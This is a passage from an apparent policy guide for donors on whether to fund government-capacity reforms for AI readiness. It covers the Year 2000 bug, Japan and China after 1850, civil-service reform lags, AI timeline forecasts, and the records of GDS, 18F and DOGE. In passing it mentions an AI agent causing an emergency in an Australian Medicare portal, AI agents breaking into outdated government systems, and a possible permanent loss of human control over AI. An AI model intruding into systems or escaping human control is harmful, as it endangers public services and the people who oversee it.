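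Defenders of the spending reply that Russia depended less on computers, and that countries which started late could use the corrected software and knowledge that others had paid for. Both points are plausible, but the first does not fit Italy well. The failures in Sheffield and the many faults that engineers found in testing show that the bug was real, but not that it justified all the spending. Repairing the big systems that paid pensions and moved money was probably worth the expense, while much of the checking of lifts, tills and office machines probably was not. The dispute will probably never end, because nobody left a group of important systems unrepaired for comparison.

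AI readiness grants will produce the same dispute. If a donor pays to secure old government software and no AI agent breaks in, some people will say the work prevented an attack and others will say it was unnecessary. The donor can at least require a record of each weakness the engineers found and have someone independent judge how serious it was.

### Japan and China after 1850

The arrival of Western industrial powers was a far slower shock, and it changed weapons, transport and much else. Of the three cases, it is the closest to transformative AI in scale. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) examines why Japan built a modern state in response and China did not.

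China appeared to have the better government. The Qing dynasty ruled through a central bureaucracy that chose officials by examination. Japan's ruler, the shogun, directly controlled only 15 percent of the country. About 260 local lords held most of the rest, with their own taxes, laws and soldiers, and Japan had no national treasury or army.

| | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| First shock | Britain wins the Opium War, 1839–42 | American warships demand open ports, 1853 |
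| First response | Limited, mostly military reforms from 1861 | Four domains overthrow the shogun, 1868 |
| Broad reform | From 1901 | Currency, land tax, schools and conscription, 1871–73 |
| War between them, 1894–95 | Loses Taiwan and pays a huge indemnity | Wins |
| Afterwards | Dynasty collapses, 1912 | Survives as an independent power |

People in both countries resisted change. In China, officials who favoured it risked being called traitors, and the authorities tore up the first working railway in 1877 amid local unrest. In Japan, peasants rose against the new taxes, schools and conscription, and samurai rebelled over their lost privileges. The Japanese government crushed these revolts, while China's leaders were divided and wavered.

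Koyama and colleagues explain the difference by country size and the direction of the threats. Their model treats a country as a line, with an enemy at one or both ends. An invader weakens as it moves inland, and a government's power weakens with distance from its capital. A government can leave a short stretch at each border unprotected without provoking a revolution. The cost of building power rises with the square of that power, so doubling a capital's strength quadruples the cost.

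Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threat at each border has a strength of 10, threats and state power both lose 1 per unit of distance, and half a unit at each end can go unprotected. Suppose also that the cost of state power is the square of its strength. A single capital in the middle then needs a strength of 9 plus half the country's length. In a country 2 units long, that is a strength of 10, which costs 100. Two regional governments, each facing one border, would need 9.5 each and cost about 180 in total, so a single government is cheaper. In a country 20 units long, the single capital needs a strength of 19, which costs 361. The two regional governments still cost about 180, so they are now cheaper.

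Japan was like the short country, so its lords had good reason to pool their resources. China was like the long one, because Russia threatened it by land in the north and European navies threatened its coast. The Chinese court let the provinces raise armies and taxes, but it limited reform because it feared losing control of them. It set up provincial assemblies only after 1901, and they helped to bring down the dynasty.

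This is a neat explanation, but the model fits a pattern its designers already knew, and they had two main cases. They also apply it to Anglo-Saxon England and the Carolingian empire, which supports it a little. Other historians stress culture and ideology, and Koyama and colleagues say their account adds to that work rather than replacing it.

The most awkward fact for the donor is that examinations and a central bureaucracy did not save China. Someone who judged China and Japan in 1850 by meritocratic recruitment would have wrongly picked China. Taxation would have been a better guide, since Japan collected more and provided more public services. *Asia's Little Divergence*, by Sng and Moriguchi, again explains the difference by size: a ruler who cannot watch distant officials has to keep taxes low and government small, or those officials will extort money from taxpayers. But knowing whether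 the leaders would agree to change would have been more informative than any measure of capacity in 1850. Japan built most of its capacity after the shock, under new rulers who had just won a civil war, and a grant cannot bring that about.

### What the three shocks imply for a faster one

| | Warning | Capacity that did most of the work | Evidence that capacity caused the result |
|---|---|---|---|
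| Covid-19 | About two months between the genome and the first big Western lockdowns | Special programmes for vaccines, and ordinary administration for delivering them | Moderate for particular programmes, weak for countries |
| Year 2000 bug | Years, with an exact date | Temporary coordination, public deadlines and contractors | Good that repairs fixed real faults, weak that all the spending was necessary |
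| Industrialisation | Decades | A new central state, built during the shock | Weak: two main cases and several rival explanations |

Governments in all three cases had time to build something after they saw the danger. Japan had 15 years between the arrival of American warships and the new government, and another 26 before it fought China. Even Operation Warp Speed took seven months to produce an authorised vaccine. An AI emergency may leave a government only days to respond. It would then have to rely on the staff, contacts, software and legal powers it already had, as the Federal Reserve did in 2008.

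A faster shock makes existing capacity more valuable, which supports the reformers' argument. But it also means that the outcome in the first week may depend on a few teams, such as those that receive warnings, protect government networks or can order a company to stop. The CDC's laboratories show how much harm poor management in one such team can do. A reform spread evenly across the civil service would mostly improve offices that have no role in the first week, though it could still help with payments and other large-scale services over the following months.

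The year 2000 repairs are the most promising model for preventing harm. Officials listed important systems, set a deadline, published progress and brought in outside programmers. A government could do the same with old software that AI agents might break into. This work would lack the fixed date that kept everyone working in 1999, so a minister or legislature would have to set a deadline and defend it against people who doubt the danger.

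This evidence justifies starting with a low estimate of the harm that a general reform would avert, although it doesn't provide a number. It justifies raising the estimate only if the applicant can name the office that would act first in an emergency and show that the reform would affect that office.

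## Estimate whether a reform would pay off in time

Even a reform of the right office does not help prepare for AI if it takes effect too late. The best-documented civil-service reforms took years to win and decades to reach most of the government, while the shortest current forecasts put powerful AI about a year away.

To estimate the payoff lag, a donor can split it into five stages and put a date on each.

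1. **Win the decision.** A legislature or minister agrees to the reform.
2. **Write the rules.** Officials turn the decision into regulations, examinations, contracts or software.
3. **Hire or retrain.** New people arrive, or existing staff learn the new way of working.
4. **Change daily practice.** Staff stop using the old procedure, even when they are busy.
5. **See results.** The public gets faster, cheaper or more accurate service.

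An applicant who promises a new law within two years has dated only the decision.

### Three reforms, stage by stage

| | Britain, Northcote–Trevelyan | US, Pendleton Act | US, reform of 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Report of 1854 | Campaign after the Civil War | March 1978 |
| Decision | 1855 for basic examinations, 1870 for open competition | January 1883 | October 1978 |
| New rules begin | 1870 in most departments | 1883, for about a tenth of federal staff | 1979 |
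| Staff and practice change | Slowly, as older officials retired | Political appointees still half the staff of a typical reformed post office after five years | Performance pay for managers by October 1981 |

In 1854 Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended that Britain choose officials by competitive examination instead of patronage. A new commission began examining candidates the following year, but departments still decided who could sit the examinations. William Gladstone's government introduced open competition 16 years after the report, through an order that needed no vote in Parliament, but the Foreign Office was still exempt.

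In 1881, a man who had failed to get a government job shot and killed President James Garfield. American reformers had by then campaigned for civil service reform for well over a decade, and the murder helped them win the Pendleton Act of 1883, which required examinations and protected staff from political dismissal. The Act at first covered only 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees, according to Government Executive (2022). President Benjamin Harrison extended it to post offices in 556 more cities in January 1893. He had just lost an election, so the order also protected his party's appointees from his successor. Coverage reached 80 percent of the civilian workforce in 1921, 38 years after the Act.

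The 1978 reform passed much more quickly. President Carter told Congress in March that the civil service had become "a bureaucratic maze", and he signed the law in October. It may have passed quickly partly because it changed little. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that it "tinkered around the edges", and the Manhattan Institute's *Radical Civil Service Reform Is Not Radical* argues that, if anything, it strengthened the old system.

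### Why post offices improved and customs houses did not

The Pendleton Act is unusually good evidence because, outside Washington, it initially applied only to post offices and customs districts with at least 50 employees. Economists can compare offices that had to reform with offices that did not, before and after the change. If errors fell by 25 percent in reformed offices and by 10 percent elsewhere, they would attribute roughly 15 percentage points of the drop to the reform.

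In *Strengthening State Capacity*, Aneja and Xu (2023) applied it to delivery errors in 2,319 cities. Clerks on the mail trains, who worked for a different branch of the postal service, recorded the errors, so a local office could not hide its mistakes. Reform reduced errors by 15 to 20 percent. In cities where carriers delivered mail to the door, each carrier also handled 8 to 10 percent more mail, and the cost per item fell by 10 to 12 percent.

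Reformed cities were larger, which could have biased the comparison. But error rates had followed similar trends in both groups before the reform, and the result held after Aneja and Xu allowed offices of different sizes to develop differently. The pattern was also similar in 1883 and 1893, so a single event in either decade is unlikely to explain it.

The improvement grew gradually and then levelled off. It did not depend on replacing staff, since half were still political appointees five years later, and Aneja and Xu found no clear change in the kind of people the post offices hired. The gains were largest in presidential election years, when unreformed offices lost many experienced workers. Most of the improvement probably came from protection against political dismissal, which helped existing staff as soon as it applied to them.

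*Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) found a less encouraging result in the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. Recruits to posts with exams were 11 percentage points less likely to have come from unskilled work and 9 points more likely to have had a professional job. Staff turnover over two years fell by 27 percent. But reformed districts did not collect significantly more revenue per dollar spent, and Moreira and Pérez saw little effect even over 20 years.

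Their main explanation is that the Act left gaps. It exempted low-paid customs posts from examinations, and the share of staff in such posts nearly doubled after the reform. It also let politicians keep choosing the collectors who ran the districts. In the post offices, by contrast, the rules covered every clerk and carrier.

The studies also measured different things. A customs house might have cleared imports faster or applied the law more accurately without raising revenue per dollar spent. Only 11 customs districts reformed, so the estimate is imprecise, and Aneja and Xu point out that their result falls within the range the customs data allow. The customs study therefore gives more reason to think that a reform can improve staff without visibly improving performance than to think that examinations do no good.

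Neither study is very reassuring about a modern hiring reform. The post offices improved mostly because the Act stopped mass dismissals after elections, and a government that already has stable staff cannot gain the same way. It could lose that stability, though, so donors should watch policies such as Schedule Policy/Career, which makes some American officials easier to dismiss.

### Measures that could work within two years

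Direct-hire authority is one of the fastest reforms available in the United States. An agency with a critical need or a severe shortage of candidates can use it to hire qualified people without ranking applicants or applying the usual preference for veterans. Congress created the power in 2002, so reformers don't need a new law. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, extended it to several kinds of AI jobs at the end of 2023.

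Federal hiring took an average of about 100 days in 2023, and in May 2025 the Trump administration set a target of under 80. Direct hire skips the ranking of applicants, but it does not raise salaries or speed up security clearances, which delayed about 250 of CISA's recruits in 2026.

The direct gain is modest. If an agency fills 50 technical posts a year and each person starts 30 days sooner, it gains 1,500 days, or about four years of one person's time. The larger benefit may be that fewer good candidates give up and take another job. An applicant for funding should be able to show how many candidates drop out while waiting for the agency to hire them.

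A donor could reasonably assume a lag of two years for a project that helps agencies use powers they already have, and six years for a reform that needs a new law but covers only a few agencies. A lag of fifteen years is closer to the British experience, though still far shorter than the time the Pendleton Act took to reach most of the federal workforce.

### What the AI forecasts predict

Forecasts of powerful AI differ partly because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project, a research group, uses three milestones:

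- **An automated coder** is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland.
- **A superhuman AI researcher** is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.
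- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same forecasters put the chance of it before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Other forecasts are later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) predicts that AI will do nearly all the work of AI research by around 2032. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a stricter version, which must also be able to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts considered 80 percent likely.

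The milestones are a guide to when AI emergencies might become much more frequent, or too severe for a government to handle, but an emergency can happen before any of them is reached. The agent in the Australian Medicare portal caused one without meeting any of the AI Futures Project's definitions.

The short forecasts depend heavily on how much AI speeds up programmers. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If each doubling took ten months, the date would be early 2030.

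Forecast timelines became shorter in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

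In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely too much on tidy tests. He reads data from inside OpenAI and Google as suggesting that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real work, and that the length of those tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November changes but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent.

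A donor should not base a grant on any one of these dates. After METR's investigation, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, a shift longer than a quick reform takes to pay off. In February, METR noted that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The model now relies more on programmers' speed, partly to reduce this sensitivity.

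### The chance that the reform comes first

The donor can test each lag against several dates with one formula. Let L be the payoff lag in years, and M the number of years from the grant to the median date for the AI milestone. Then:

chance that the reform takes effect first = M ÷ (M + L)

When the lag equals the median wait, the chance is one half by definition. Like most forecasters, the formula also leaves a fair chance that AI arrives much later than the median. It is a rule of thumb, but it fits one detailed forecast well. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. Fitting the formula to the 2030 figure gives a median wait of 2.25 years and a 79 percent chance by January 2035.

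For a grant made at the start of 2027, M is 1 if the median date for the milestone is the start of 2028, 5 if it is the start of 2032, and 23 if it is the start of 2050. If a reform would take six years from the grant to come into force, its chance of being in force before a milestone with a 2032 median is 5 ÷ (5 + 6), or 45 percent.

| Payoff lag | Median 2028 | Median 2032 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
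| 2 years | 33% | 71% | 92% |
| 6 years | 14% | 45% | 79% |
| 15 years | 6% | 25% | 61% |

The 2028 column is sensitive to small changes in the median. Making the median six months later raises the chance for a reform with a two-year lag from 33 to 43 percent. A donor who finds the three medians equally plausible can average across each row, which gives 66 percent for a two-year lag, 46 percent for six years and 31 percent for fifteen.

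Accounting for delay can change whether a grant passes the test for funding a reform mainly for AI reasons. Hypothetical grant C passed both parts, with 40 units of ordinary benefits and 80 of AI readiness, compared with 100 for the best AI-specific grant. Suppose the donor had reached the 80 by assuming that the reform would always be ready in time. With a six-year lag and the averaged figure, readiness falls to 37. The grant then fails both parts, because readiness is less than half of its value and the total is only 77. Even with a two-year lag, the total is about 93, which is still below 100. The comparison is fair only if the donor has also reduced the value of the AI-specific grant for its own delay, since a new testing laboratory takes time to build.

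### Reforms that arrive late or stay incomplete

A reform that misses the first emergency may still help in later ones. Suppose one equally harmful AI emergency occurs each year from 2027 to 2036. A reform in force from the start of 2029 would be in place for eight of the ten, and one in force from the start of 2033 would be in place for four. A reform that takes fifteen years would miss them all. An early emergency could also lead politicians to pass a reform, much as Garfield's murder did, so a donor might get good value from having a bill drafted in advance.

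This reply works well for cyber attacks and surges in benefit claims, which can recur, but badly for a permanent loss of human control over AI, where the government may get no second chance. Mowshowitz thinks such a point of no return in 2027 is unlikely but realistic. For that danger, the lag table gives the relevant figures. Also, if AI can soon do almost all office work, a better system for recruiting human officials may be worth less by the time it is ready.

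Reformers can also say that a government can benefit from a reform before finishing it. The post offices' performance improved while half their staff were still political appointees. But partial reform failed in the customs houses, where politicians kept their power over the top jobs and managers could avoid the examinations when hiring. A donor can therefore accept a project that starts with one agency, but should be wary of one that covers every agency and exempts the most important posts.

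### Whether AI could speed up reform

AI might shorten the payoff lag. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, co-wrote *The Agentic State*, a paper on how governments could use AI agents. He told ChinaTalk that a government in a crisis could create or completely redesign a service in a day with existing technology. He thinks that by 2031, governments that manage the change well could complete almost any public service in about a minute.

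But even Estonia, which has one of the most digital governments in the world, has not automated decisions that require judgement about photographs and risks, such as whether a café may put tables on the pavement. AI also creates work for governments. Ilves describes a flood of information requests and grant applications that people write with AI, and fears that officials will respond by demanding more forms and personal visits, which would slow services down.

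AI helps most with writing the rules and changing daily practice, and least with winning political approval. Suppose a reform has a six-year lag, with three years for politics and three for everything else. If AI halves the time for everything else, the lag falls to four and a half years, and the chance that the reform pays off before a milestone with a median date of 2032 rises from 45 to 53 percent. If the median date is 2028, the chance rises only from 14 to 18 percent.

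Even that may be optimistic for the US federal government. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that its software contracts don't reflect how cheap programming has become, and that the government could take decades to start paying less. State governments may offer quicker tests. North Carolina's legislature has asked its personnel director to propose a complete replacement for the state's civil-service system, and the Recoding America Fund has supported fellows who help with the work. A donor who backed a project like this would be starting after part of the political decision had been made, though the legislature still has to accept the proposal.

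### Reforms that leaders undo

Leaders can also reverse a reform before it pays off. The main experiment of the 1978 reform was performance pay for middle managers. Congress replaced the scheme in 1984, three years after it became compulsory, and abolished its successor in 1993. The Trump administration closed the digital service unit 18F in 2025.

To include this risk, the donor can multiply the chance that the reform would be in time by the chance that it survives until it pays off. If leaders have a 10 percent chance of abandoning a reform each year, one that takes two years to pay off has an 81 percent chance of surviving that long, compared with 53 percent for a six-year reform and 21 percent for a fifteen-year one. For a milestone with a median date of 2032, the combined chances are 58, 24 and 5 percent.

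The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the true risk depends on who gains from keeping the reform. The Pendleton Act survived partly because outgoing presidents, like Harrison, could use it to keep their appointees in their jobs. An applicant with a long project should be able to explain why the next government would want to keep it.

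## Judge a digital service unit: GDS, 18F, the US Digital Service and DOGE

Digital service units are probably the fastest way to add general capacity, but political leaders can close them even faster. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) replaced the government's main websites within two years of the proposal. The Trump administration closed one American unit, 18F, by email around midnight. It turned another, the US Digital Service, into the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose main aim was to cut spending and staff.

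A digital service unit is a team of technologists inside government, and it can have up to four powers. Spending controls let it block other departments' large technology purchases. Service standards let it decide whether a new service is good enough to open to the public. Its own engineers let it build things without a contractor, and access to other agencies' systems lets it repair or change them.

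| | GDS around 2014 | 18F | US Digital Service | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending controls | Yes | No | No | Pressed agencies to end contracts, grants and leases |
| Service standards | Binding | Advice only | Advice only | None |
| Own engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to agencies' systems | Limited | By invitation | Usually by invitation, with White House backing | Very broad, by presidential order |
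| Basis | Ministers' decision | Agency's decision | White House decision | Presidential orders |

None of the four had a law of its own to protect it.

### Britain: a fast start and a long decline

In 2010 the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox advised the British government to put one central team in charge of its websites. GDS started in the Cabinet Office the following year, with strong support from its minister, Francis Maude. In October 2012 GDS replaced the two main government sites with GOV.UK, and by the end of 2014 more than 300 public bodies had moved to the new site.

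The benefits took about two years to appear, far less time than for any of the civil-service laws. GDS could move quickly because it built something new and could overrule departments that wanted to keep their own sites. It also refused or reduced many of their technology purchases. GDS estimated that these controls saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016. Such estimates are hard to check, because a department might have dropped a bad project anyway, or might have paid for it later under another name.

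Auditors looked more closely at Verify, a system that let people prove their identity online through private companies. In 2016 GDS expected Verify to have 25 million users by 2020, but by February 2019 it had 3.6 million. Only 48 percent of sign-up attempts succeeded, against a forecast of 90 percent. GDS had cut its estimate of the benefits from £873 million to £217 million, and the National Audit Office could not reproduce even the lower figure. The system had cost at least £154 million by the end of 2018, and the government closed it in 2023. Computer Weekly's *Delivering better government after three decades of disappointment* lists it among Britain's failed technology programmes and blames a habit of calling in digital teams only after ministers have settled the policy. A simpler problem was that GDS could not make the big departments rely on Verify, and the tax authority kept its own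 identity system.

The best evidence on emergencies comes from March 2020, when Britain had something close to the imagined tenfold surge in unemployment claims. About 950,000 people applied for Universal Credit in two weeks, up from the usual 100,000. The benefit had started badly, and Computer Weekly counts it as a failure too, but in 2013 GDS staff helped the welfare department begin rebuilding the software. After they left, the department hired its own team. That team was still there seven years later and kept most payments on time. But Verify became a bottleneck, and tens of thousands of people waited in an online queue to prove who they were. The department relaxed its checks to cope, and the share of Universal Credit spending that it overpaid rose from 9.4 percent to 14.5 percent within a year.

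GDS itself took four days to build a website where medically vulnerable people could ask for food and other help. Engineers already on the payroll can evidently build a service this quickly in a crisis. But they could not repair the underlying records as quickly. Officials failed to reach about 375,000 vulnerable people by phone because the health service had wrong or missing numbers for them.

By then GDS had lost much of its power. Maude left the Cabinet Office in 2015, and the head of GDS, Mike Bracken, resigned a few months later. In 2021 the government moved standards and spending approvals to a new office, leaving GDS mainly to run shared products such as GOV.UK.

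A government review in January 2025 estimated that 28 percent of central government's systems were outdated "legacy" technology, slightly up from a year earlier. It also estimated that better use of technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year, though none of that has been saved yet. The first figure matters more for AI readiness. After 14 years of GDS, the public had much better websites, but the old systems behind them were still there, and an AI agent looking for a way in would probably try those. The Medicare portal in Australia was a system of this kind.

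The government responded by merging GDS with the office that had taken its powers, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, an arrangement that lasted about eighteen months. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and sent GDS to the ministry responsible for culture, media and sport. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, GDS will keep modernising public services there, while the Cabinet Office takes charge of AI adoption in the civil service and of the AI Security Institute. This put the specialist AI body closer to the centre of power and GDS further from it. Burnham also dropped a national digital identity scheme that, according to a former minister, nobody had ever costed (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

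GDS still approves large technology purchases, according to CNews' *Британскую госслужбу цифровых услуг отфутболивают в третье по счету ведомство* (2026), a Russian account of reporting by The Register. But a unit in the culture ministry may find it hard to reject the tax authority's purchases. Laura Gilbert, who used to run data science in the prime minister's office, told The Register that the earlier move had already restricted GDS considerably. She also warned that when moves go unexplained, technologists look for other jobs and the best ones find them first.

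### America: two units from one disaster

HealthCare.gov, the website for buying health insurance under President Obama's reform, opened on 1 October 2013. Only six people could enrol on the first day. A small group of engineers, several of them from technology companies, got the site working tolerably within about two months. The White House concluded that it needed such people permanently.

The US government created two units in 2014. 18F, in the General Services Administration (GSA), worked for agencies that invited it and charged them for its time. The US Digital Service, in the White House budget office, took on urgent problems and sometimes arrived uninvited. Eaves and Hartley (2025), in *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*, compare 18F to the Peace Corps and the Digital Service to the Marines. They think the two came to complement each other because 18F joined projects early enough to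 prevent crises that the Digital Service would otherwise have had to fix.

18F had a sensible method. Its staff advised several agencies at once, and when the same problem kept coming up, they published a guide to it and then built a shared product so that nobody had to solve it again. One product let agencies set up websites that already met federal security and accessibility rules. Eaves and Hartley also credit an 18F tool for comparing contract prices with saving hundreds of millions of dollars, but Hartley co-founded 18F, so a donor would want an auditor's figure before relying on theirs.

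GSA's inspector general, however, found that 18F had lost about $32 million by mid-2016, although it was supposed to cover its costs, and that it had used 100 pieces of software without the required approval. In 2023 the inspector general found that officials had misled agencies by telling them that Login.gov, an identity system 18F had started, met a federal standard for checking identity when it did not. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* blames 18F for this, which seems harsh, since 18F's parent organisation had taken over the product. The article also credits 18F with regaining some of its customers' trust in its last four years or so.

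Some of these breaches came from the impatience that made the unit useful. A team that waits for approval of every piece of software will not be much faster than the agency it is helping. But Login.gov protects the accounts of people claiming benefits, and an AI-assisted fraudster would exploit the gap that officials concealed. A funder can support a unit that breaks slow procurement rules and still insist that outsiders test the security of what it builds.

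18F's best-known project was Direct File, which it built with the IRS and the US Digital Service to let people file simple tax returns online for free. About 141,000 people in 12 states used it in 2024. In 2025, about 297,000 people in 25 states used it, roughly 1 percent of those eligible. The Treasury put the 2025 cost at $41 million, or $138 a return. That is expensive, but most software costs are fixed, so the cost per return would have fallen if more people had used it. The administration withdrew Direct File before the 2026 tax season.

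On 1 March 2025 GSA told 18F's roughly 85 staff that their work was "non-critical". Elon Musk, who led DOGE, had written a month earlier that the unit had been "deleted". By GSA's count, 18F had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and several other federal bodies.

### From the Digital Service to DOGE

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, keeping its initials, and moved it out of the budget office to become a standalone unit within the White House. He also created a temporary DOGE organisation inside it. He could do this by presidential order because the unit had "no independent statutory basis", according to its acting head, quoted in the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026).

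The same order told agencies to give the unit full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems. The old Digital Service had needed agencies to trust it. DOGE staff went into the systems that make federal payments, hold personnel files and record Social Security numbers, often over the objections of the officials in charge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let them keep using Social Security data while a lawsuit continued. The following January, the Justice Department told a court that a DOGE employee at the Social Security Administration had signed an agreement with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. The department had found no evidence that the group received any data.

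It may be impossible to establish everything that DOGE looked at. Don Moynihan, a public administration scholar and fierce critic of DOGE, writes in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech* that GAO found DOGE had eliminated the records needed to check whether it had entered certain sensitive systems. GAO had trouble getting answers of any kind. It identified 206 people who worked for DOGE in the White House up to the end of January 2026, at least 128 of whom had left by then. The White House did not provide their training records or financial disclosures. Nine other agencies supplied details for 64 of them and had disclosures from 38. Some of the rest may have filed with a different agency, so the figures are better evidence of poor oversight than of misconduct.

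By July 2026 DOGE's website listed $110 billion in savings from ending contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reports that DOGE did not use its own stated method for most of the contract savings, and that nobody could verify the method behind 96 percent of the grant savings. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion from a military health system contract that the Defense Department never ended or reduced. Officials were already ending 108 of the 264 listed leases before DOGE existed.

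The 264 leases hardly affect the total, since together they came to $53.5 million, or about 0.05 percent of it. The contract and grant figures matter far more. GAO saw potential savings in some of the contracts it reviewed, but it found that nobody knows how much was actually saved on contracts and grants. Moynihan goes further and writes that DOGE did not save money at all.

The staff losses are much better documented. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 people left 22 large agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined, shrinking the workforce by more than 11 percent. About one employee in six left, a figure critics sometimes cite as the total loss without counting the new hires. Several presidential orders and a government-wide resignation offer led to these losses, so DOGE was not solely responsible for them.

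Averages also hide deep cuts to agencies that matter in an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by only about 1 percent, but CISA, an agency within it, lost about a third of its staff.

### What DOGE's defenders claim

DOGE's website eventually claimed $214 billion in total savings, including those from job cuts. The Western Journal's *OPM's Absorption of DOGE Was a Corrupt System Protecting Itself* concedes that critics were partly right about the arithmetic, but argues that DOGE was pushing in the right direction at a time of enormous deficits. It says DOGE failed because bureaucracies outlast reformers. In 1984 a commission under President Reagan identified $424 billion of possible savings over three years, and Washington adopted only a fraction of its proposals. On this view, DOGE ended the same way when the government's personnel office absorbed it in late 2025.

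The history is a fair warning to anyone who funds a reform commission, but it explains DOGE less well. DOGE had the support of the president and the richest man in the world, and access to most of the government's systems. It still claimed savings of only about a tenth of the $2 trillion Musk first suggested in October 2024, or about a fifth of his later $1 trillion target. Saying that DOGE was heading in the right direction is also a weak defence when cuts cost money. Moynihan cites an inspector general's finding that cuts at the tax agency reduced what it collected from wealthy tax evaders.

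A better defence is that DOGE proved government can change quickly. Ezra Klein, who does not admire DOGE, has observed that it did far more to the state than people had thought possible. The UnPopulist's *No, We Do Not Need a ‘Good’ DOGE* replies that DOGE moved fast largely by breaking the law while Congress looked away, so its speed is little evidence of what a lawful reformer could do. Courts have disagreed about particular actions, but the general point holds for a donor, who cannot buy that kind of speed with a grant and should not want to.

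The temporary DOGE organisation expired on 4 July 2026. The renamed Digital Service still formally exists, though Moynihan thinks it is inactive except for a website and some projects it inherited.

Two newer bodies have taken over part of the work. The National Design Studio, which Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia has led since August 2025, redesigns federal websites. The US Tech Force recruits engineers, mostly early in their careers, for about two years each. According to Moynihan's *The Department of Now*, it has cut its recruitment target from 1,000 to 500. Moynihan calls the Design Studio's work superficial and estimates that DOGE removed 20,000 technologists from government. If that estimate is roughly right, a full Tech Force would replace about one in forty of them. Those 500 engineers could still be valuable in AI emergencies if they joined the few teams that would act first. A donor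 could ask the personnel office where it is sending them.

### Greenway's case for replacement

Andrew Greenway, who helped to found GDS and wrote the American reform plan with Pahlka, now argues that many government institutions cannot be reformed and have to be replaced. He made the case in *The Case Against Government Reform*, an October 2026 podcast episode from High Variance, where he also discusses what DOGE got right and why removing a large share of the top civil servants at once might help. His view comes partly from his own career. He recalls that his colleagues in the ordinary civil service were exceptional, often better than those he had met in business, but that together they achieved less than they should have. He then joined GDS, a new institution, where he saw things work.

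Software engineers call his method the "strangler fig", after a plant that grows around a tree until the tree dies. They build a new system beside the old one and move the work across piece by piece. The old system keeps running until the new one can take over, so a failure along the way does limited damage. GOV.UK grew this way as it absorbed hundreds of older sites.

Greenway also gives a reason to hurry. Some public services stay affordable only because many people give up on the tedious application. If AI agents fill in the forms for everyone, those services could run out of money or staff. An institution that has relied for decades on tedious forms to limit demand may not be able to redesign itself in time.

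The best reply starts from the distinction in *The Moving Ministry* (Kattel, 2026) between institutional innovation and institutional churn, which is change for its own sake. British prime ministers can create, move or abolish a department almost at will, while many continental governments need new laws and sometimes years. Britain's record suggests that replacing institutions is not enough to make government better. The department that Burnham abolished was three and a half years old, and GDS has had to adjust to changes in who controls it for much of its existence. GDS could start quickly because British institutions are easy to replace, but this also let later governments weaken it.

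Moving a team between departments is not what Greenway means by replacement, but a donor cannot control which version a government chooses. DOGE replaced the Digital Service and 18F before anything was ready to take over their work, which is the reverse of the strangler fig approach. It seems safest to fund replacement one service at a time and require that the old service stay open until the new one has handled real users and a simulated surge.

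### What to check before funding a unit

If a digital service unit exists only by ministerial or presidential decision, another such decision can abolish it. Moynihan wants Congress to create a department for digital services, with its own budget and hiring powers, that answers to Congress as well as the president. That would make abolition harder and more public, but it would not guarantee that the department had any staff. The Department of Education exists by law, and it lost over 45 percent of its workforce in 2025. Creating a department would also take years, so the wait for benefits would be closer to six years than two.

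How a unit is funded needs the same scrutiny. 18F had to keep selling its services to agencies, and Eaves and Hartley think this sometimes kept it from working on the most critical needs. An agency with old, neglected software may be the least likely to pay for a review of it.

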